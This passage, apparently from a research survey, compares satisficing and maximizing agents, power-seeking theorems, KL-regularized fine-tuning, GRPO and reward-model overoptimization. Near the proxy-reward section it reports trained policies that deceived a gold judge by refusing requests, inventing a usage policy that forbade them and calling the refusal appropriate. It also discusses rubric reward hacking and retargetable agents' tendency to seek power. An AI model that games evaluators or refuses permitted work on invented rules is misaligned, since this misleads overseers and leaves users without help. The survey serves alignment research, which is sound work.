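Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent choosing among outcomes, where a set B of outcomes contains n copies of a set A. They prove that, of all the ways to reassign utilities among the outcomes, at least n times as many make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. For example, if two outcomes are available to an agent that survives and only one to an agent that dies, at least twice as many assignments favor survival as favor death. The result holds for maximizers, Boltzmann agents, satisficers that choose uniformly among acceptable outcomes, agents that take the best of k random draws, and quantilizers with a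 uniform reference. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents retargetable, because changing the utilities can redirect them from one outcome to another. Since staying active and acquiring resources keep more outcomes available, they argue that retargetable agents tend to seek power.

The theorem shows that softness does not remove this tendency, but not that every soft agent is dangerous. It also covers agents that minimize utility, and even uniform random choice favours the larger set. Averaged over the six assignments, all three agents in the table survive two times out of three because the average treats every ending alike. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI.

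A non-uniform reference breaks the symmetry. Suppose π0 accepts being switched off 98% of the time and reaches each of two other outcomes 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 then avoids being switched off at most 4% of the time, whatever the utilities. A tilt with β = 1 avoids it more than 99% of the time if being switched off is worth 0 and the other two outcomes are worth 10 and 5. The quantilizer therefore rarely seeks power because its reference rarely does, while the tilt keeps that resistance only if β times the differences in utility is small.

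*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes limiting the amount of optimization as a uniform restriction on an agent's planning, and predicts that it would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

### Agents that aim for a target

Some researchers have tried to build the aspiration level into the agent's goal, so that the agent has no reason to exceed it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lets a user specify acceptable ranges for several quantities at once, such as buying a total of ten apples and oranges for at most €1 each. The agent must bring the expected totals into those ranges.

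Updating the target as the agent acts is difficult. If the agent needs 10 points and receives 15 on its first move, it then needs −5 from its remaining moves, which may be impossible. Dima and colleagues therefore choose a target for each possible next state in advance, so that all the targets are attainable and average to the original one.

With a single quantity, the agent picks a candidate action by any criterion the designer likes, then randomizes between it and an action on the other side of the target so that the expected value equals the target. On the five actions with a target of exactly 3, an agent whose candidate is worth 4 could take it half the time and an action worth 2 the other half. With d quantities, the method uses d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround the target. Dima and colleagues prove that the method always meets an attainable target in a known, finite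 environment that never returns to an earlier state. Computation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions and polynomially with d. They could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d.

The guarantee applies to averages, so individual outcomes can still be bad. Its main safety benefit is the freedom to choose among the many policies that meet the aspiration level, which limits how much the agent pursues. Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom to prefer actions that keep results predictable, stay close to a default policy, or avoid states from which the agent could cause great disorder. They warn against fully optimizing these criteria and propose a softmax over them instead, reasoning that a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

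Learning such behaviour from experience has proved harder than computing it. Earlier experiments supervised by Jobst Heitzig, one of the paper's co-authors, adapted Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action. The agents had promising results on repeated bandit problems but did not do well in small grid worlds. A maximizer only needs its estimates to rank the best action first, but an agent that aims for a particular total needs accurate estimates. The estimates were too low early in training, so agents took the highest-reward actions whatever their target and overshot it. Subtracting each reward from the remaining target worked better than rescaling the target to what seemed attainable, because it let agents correct an overshoot later in the same episode.

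## What trained language models do

The guarantees above apply to exact policies, but training a language model only approximates one. "Softmax" can also mean several things in a language model, most of them unrelated to reward.

### Three things called softmax

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. These scores are not rewards. The formula can produce any set of positive probabilities if their logarithms are used as the scores, so we can't tell from the output layer's use of softmax whether a model is maximizing, satisficing or doing neither.

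Developers choose the sampling temperature when they run the model. The temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, whether or not they lead to good responses.

Only the exponential tilt, the policy that KL-regularized training aims at, depends on reward. In the earlier example, a familiar action is worth 3 and an unusual action is worth 4, with reference probabilities of 90% and 10%. If each action is a single token, tilting by β = ln 2 gives the better action a probability of 18%, and doubling β raises this to 31%. Keeping β = ln 2 and halving the sampling temperature instead squares the odds between the two tokens, which lowers the better action's probability from 18% to 5%.

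*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar difference in a trained model. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 concentrated the model's choices and raised its mean reward, because the model already favoured better options. But it did not strengthen the pattern training had produced, in which the direction the model tends to move between states can be predicted from a single number for each state.

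### The KL penalty in fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and the training algorithm makes those with high scores more likely. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score usually arrives at the end of a response, while the KL penalty accumulates token by token. Each token subtracts

(1/β) (ln π(token) − ln π0(token))

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. Over a whole response, these amounts add up to (1/β) ln(π/π0), and the average over the policy's own responses is the KL term in the objective J.

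The multiplier 1/β is the KL coefficient. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common value. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher, the better one is exp(0.1/0.001) = exp(100) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the target policy. The table shows other coefficients, along with the target policy's probability of producing the best of five responses that are equally likely under the reference and score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

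| KL coefficient | Odds for a reward gap of 0.1 | Chance of the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 31% |
| 0.36 | 1.3 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | Almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | Almost 100% |

A coefficient of 0.36 reproduces the softmax from the example with five actions. At 0.001, the target policy is a maximizer for practical purposes.

A response can still be more likely than a higher-reward one under the target if it is sufficiently more likely under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two responses are equally likely under the target when their reward gap equals the coefficient times the difference in their log probabilities under π0. In one of their simulations, the two good options scored 0.75 and 1, and the first had a log probability 1.9 nats higher under π0. They should therefore be equally likely at a coefficient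 of 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. The difference in log probability can be much larger for long responses. A gap of 0.1 nats per token comes to 100 nats over a thousand tokens, enough to cancel the factor of exp(100) above.

The KL penalty does little to limit the total probability of good responses. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly one time in 1,000. A policy that always answers correctly, and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers, diverges from it by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.007 points, while the gain in expected reward is almost a full point.

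The popular training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) weakens the penalty further. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that this standard deviation shrinks as the policy concentrates on one output, so the penalty counts for less relative to reward. With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses pass and 0.1 when 99% do. Dividing by it makes a penalty coefficient of 0.001 act like 0.0005 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

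Because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of responses, adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all has no effect. GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, but that average rises as the policy improves. Training therefore keeps favoring higher-scoring responses as long as scores within a group differ, instead of stopping once responses are good enough.

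### Mode collapse

After reinforcement learning, language models often give less varied responses, a problem called mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even perfect training would often cause this, because the target policy lacks diversity. When rewards vary and the KL coefficient is small, that policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. A rare correct answer also stays rare relative to a common one if both earn the same reward, whatever the coefficient.

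*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to prove that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Its proof relies on the tilted policy giving a positive probability to every action that has one under the reference. But a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is also positive, and a response that unlikely will almost certainly never be sampled.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL term opposes but does not remove. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy ends up choosing outcomes in proportion to their reward. Such a policy neither maximizes reward nor has a threshold for what is good enough. On the five actions, it would give probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

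GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several coefficients and random seeds, all but one run of the standard method collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model was already more likely to output.

This collapse is more extreme than the argument predicts, since the exact target would be lopsided but still include both answers. The runs that settled on 2 even reversed the original preference. The objective explains why training doesn't restore diversity, but at least some of the collapse must have come from the training process.

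Their remedy, called MARA, uses a threshold τ. Responses below τ keep their reward. For responses above it, MARA picks the one most likely under the reference, z, and gives every other acceptable response y the reward

r(z) + (1/β) (ln π0(z) − ln π0(y))

The extra term cancels the reference's weighting of acceptable responses, so the target policy makes them all equally likely. With a uniform reference and r(z) = τ, this policy is the clipped tilt. MARA is therefore closer to satisficing than ordinary KL-regularized training, although it was designed to increase variety.

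In many runs of the experiment with MARA, the model produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions and scored its answers with a second reward model that was not used in training. The two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for another standard method, with standard errors of about 0.1. In this experiment, τ was an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so it rose as the model improved and was not a fixed standard for what was good enough. In a drug-design task, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but their structures were not consistently more varied.

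### How much of the penalty reasoning training keeps

Recent papers on reasoning models disagree about whether to use the KL penalty. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical reasoning model, sets the coefficient to zero, on the grounds that the policy moves far from the reference anyway and that training can be stable without the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also omit it by default because they saw no improvement from it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a small penalty for long training runs. In its tests, a coefficient of 0.0001 slowed the loss of entropy, and the penalty also made training more stable.

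A KL coefficient too small to make the target moderate can still affect training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares coefficients of 0 and 0.005 in models that learn from their own certainty. At two model sizes, the penalty slowed the growth of certainty and the fall in entropy. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the KL penalty reduced the gains from training on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but helped preserve the model's factual accuracy and the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

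Entropy can fall even when the penalty is present. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributes this to GRPO, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, but in a way that favours increases over decreases. GRPO also gives every token in a successful response the same credit, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success. The KL term mostly pulls probabilities back up towards the reference when they fall below it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise attributes the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens in above-average responses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a variant of GRPO designed to slow the collapse ended with an entropy of 0.20 instead of 0.12, and its average score on familiar kinds of test was nearly the same (43.5 instead of 44.1).

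Low entropy doesn't show that a model is a maximizer, since a satisficer could also find one correct answer and keep repeating it. Low entropy can also hurt performance over many attempts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which GRPO made single attempts more accurate but lowered the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts to below the original model's.

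### How close trained policies come to the tilt

The probabilities of whole responses are hard to compare with the tilt because there are too many possible responses to count. Song and Zhu avoided this problem by giving Qwen3.5-9B only a few options at a time. In one task, the model chose which of seven safety tests to run next, and in the other, it chose among four possible next steps in checking a heat-conduction problem. Each option had a fixed reward that was not stated in the prompt. Song and Zhu trained the model for eight rounds with a coefficient of 0.375 and sampled 4,096 choices from each starting point after every round.

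The tilt formula predicts how far each probability should move from its original value. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. These predictions include one fitted number per task, because the policy moved less than the formula predicts with the stated coefficient. It behaved as if the coefficient were 3.0 times its stated value in the first task and 3.5 times in the second.

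Each round used the previous round's policy as its new reference, so the penalty weakened over time. If every round reached its exact target, eight rounds with a coefficient of 0.375 would produce the same policy as one round at 0.375/8, or about 0.05, but the measured policies matched coefficients of about 0.14 and 0.16. When Song and Zhu varied the coefficient in the first task, the trained policy came close to the target at values of 1.5 or more. They attribute the gap at smaller values to the limited number of training steps.

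The tilt is therefore a fair approximation when there are few options and the penalty is fairly strong. If the same pattern extends to a coefficient of 0.001, most of a trained model's moderation comes from stopping training, and very little comes from the penalty. Such a model would resemble the interrupted maximizer more than an agent that weighs reward against divergence.

A trained policy's performance also depends on the training procedure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures that have the same optimal policy. One resets the reference to the current policy at intervals, and the other keeps the original reference and lowers the KL coefficient on a matching schedule. Both did better than a fixed coefficient, but resetting did best. The two would have performed equally well if training always reached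 the optimal policy.

Some training may not even aim at the tilt. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, as commonly implemented, may in effect estimate KL(π0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π0). An objective with that penalty has a different optimum:

π(a) = (1/β) π0(a) / (Λ − r(a))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The policy has the same form as Softsatisficing, in which probability is inversely proportional to the distance from a target. On the five actions, a coefficient of about 2.2 gives Λ = 5, and so the same policy as Softsatisficing with a target of 5. But Λ is not an aspiration level, because no action can reach it. If an action worth 10 appears, Λ moves above 10.

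### Proxy reward and true quality

The best-known measurements of what happens under a wrong reward come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

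R = d (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the proxy model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), so all the improvement is gone once the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

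At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty increased the proxy score but did not measurably increase the gold score. In that experiment, stopping training earlier would have protected true quality about as well as the penalty did.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much its designers know. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the gold rewards of responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If a policy stays within a KL budget of K nats and learns from M comparisons between responses, its expected gain is at most

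σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K beyond the logarithm cannot improve the bound, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends a budget that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles that logarithm when p is near 1, which raises the possible gain by about 40%. The predicted shape fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, with an R² of 97% to 99%. This gives designers a principled way to set a KL budget, but the budget depends on how reliable the proxy is and not on what reward would be good enough.

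The rise and fall also appears in newer training methods that use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on a separate medical test. The stronger judge's scores for the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell almost 22 points from their peak by step 600.

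A model that stopped improving its score at an adequate level might have avoided part of this decline. Yang and colleagues instead removed a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut worked every time. With about half the criteria removed, the average late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medicine. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) reduces the influence of proxy scores that seem unreliable. Its proxy score was lower than ordinary GRPO's (0.549 versus 0.564), but its score from an independent judge was higher (0.317 versus 0.271).

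Better judges do not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat the original model when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when the same class of judges compared the answers without it. The rubric omitted qualities such as conciseness and factual precision.

The gold standard can also fail, as Liu and colleagues found when they used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge. As usual, proxy scores rose and gold scores fell for policies trained against simple judges. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring got very high gold scores, but they did it by deceiving the gold judge. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then declared the refusal appropriate. One such policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing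 benchmark with a different judge.

Capping the reward is the closest of these remedies to satisficing. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests a method that adds a reward to each token's score as Qwen3-8B generates text. When the reward was uncapped and had a large enough weight, the total reward could rise while GPT-4's evaluations of the answers got worse. With a tight cap on the reward per token, this did not happen even at higher weights. The result supports the idea behind the clipped tilt, but the method always chose the highest-scoring token, so the policy was not a softmax. A per-token cap also doesn't set a total reward at which a whole response counts as good enough.

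### Language models with targets

A more direct test gives a model a goal that it can overshoot. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, this way in text simulations of 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In the simplest relevant task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model could increase the quantity but not reduce it, so it had to wait when the quantity was too high. Both models mostly succeeded.

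With two independent quantities, both models sometimes did well for dozens of steps and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added to the second quantity, usually by five units at a time, and finished almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 on and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped but did not prevent all such failures.

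Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimizers, but the models were not maximizing the rewards they saw. In the run with the 11,000-unit overshoot, adding 325 units at step 99 earned 325 points for consumption and incurred a penalty of about 110,000 for being over the target. A competent maximizer would have stopped long before, as would a satisficer. The steady increases of five look more like a model copying its own recent actions, one of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider. They also suggest a learned habit of maximizing and a drift in the model's internal state. They report no overall failure rates, so the experiment shows that these breakdowns happen but not how often.

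*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tests when models stop searching, using agents that can either keep querying a source of information or give an answer. The agents often queried a source again after judging it useless. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it had explicit permission to stop, but it did so regardless of the evidence. Telling the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the stopping rule, or counting the failures for them, did not make them stop based on the evidence either. Many continued until they ran out of actions, and only the larger Qwen3-32B based its stopping partly on its own judgements. A satisficer needs to use its judgement of what it has found to decide when to stop, and most of these agents did not. However, the test is about giving up on a bad source, so it doesn't show whether the agents would stop after finding a good one.

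### Thresholds at inference

Developers can also impose a standard from outside the model as it generates text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents one such method, SITAlign, as satisficing in Simon's sense. SITAlign maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold.

The threshold came from a small experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 responses to each prompt in a set, and a reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged the same responses and rated more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 as harmless, so raising the score further would gain little.

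At each token, SITAlign maximizes the expected helpfulness of the finished response minus a KL penalty, subject to a minimum for its expected harmlessness. The solution is again an exponential tilt:

π(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(β (r₁(a) + λ r₂(a)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the helpfulness and harmlessness expected after token a. The weight λ is zero if the policy meets the threshold without it, and otherwise just large enough to meet the threshold. The method estimates λ with a quick approximation, so the policy may miss the threshold slightly.

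SITAlign has an aspiration level for the secondary reward but not for helpfulness. That level applies to an average, so individual responses can still fall short of it.

The threshold helped in tests. SITAlign scored 22.3% higher on helpfulness than a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, but lower on harmlessness. For this comparison, the harmlessness threshold was set at a level where GPT-4 rated the responses at least as good as the baseline's half the time. Raising the threshold reduced helpfulness, and beyond a certain point it hardly improved GPT-4's harmlessness ratings. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds also reduce over-optimization.

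*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor that estimates λ in advance from a small set of examples and adds the weighted safety term to the reward, so existing methods can use the combined score unmodified. For token-by-token methods, this is a heuristic that does not guarantee the policy meets the safety limit. Best-of-N sampling gave the best results at inference. Unlike a hard satisficer, it always draws a fixed number of responses, then picks the one with the highest combined score.
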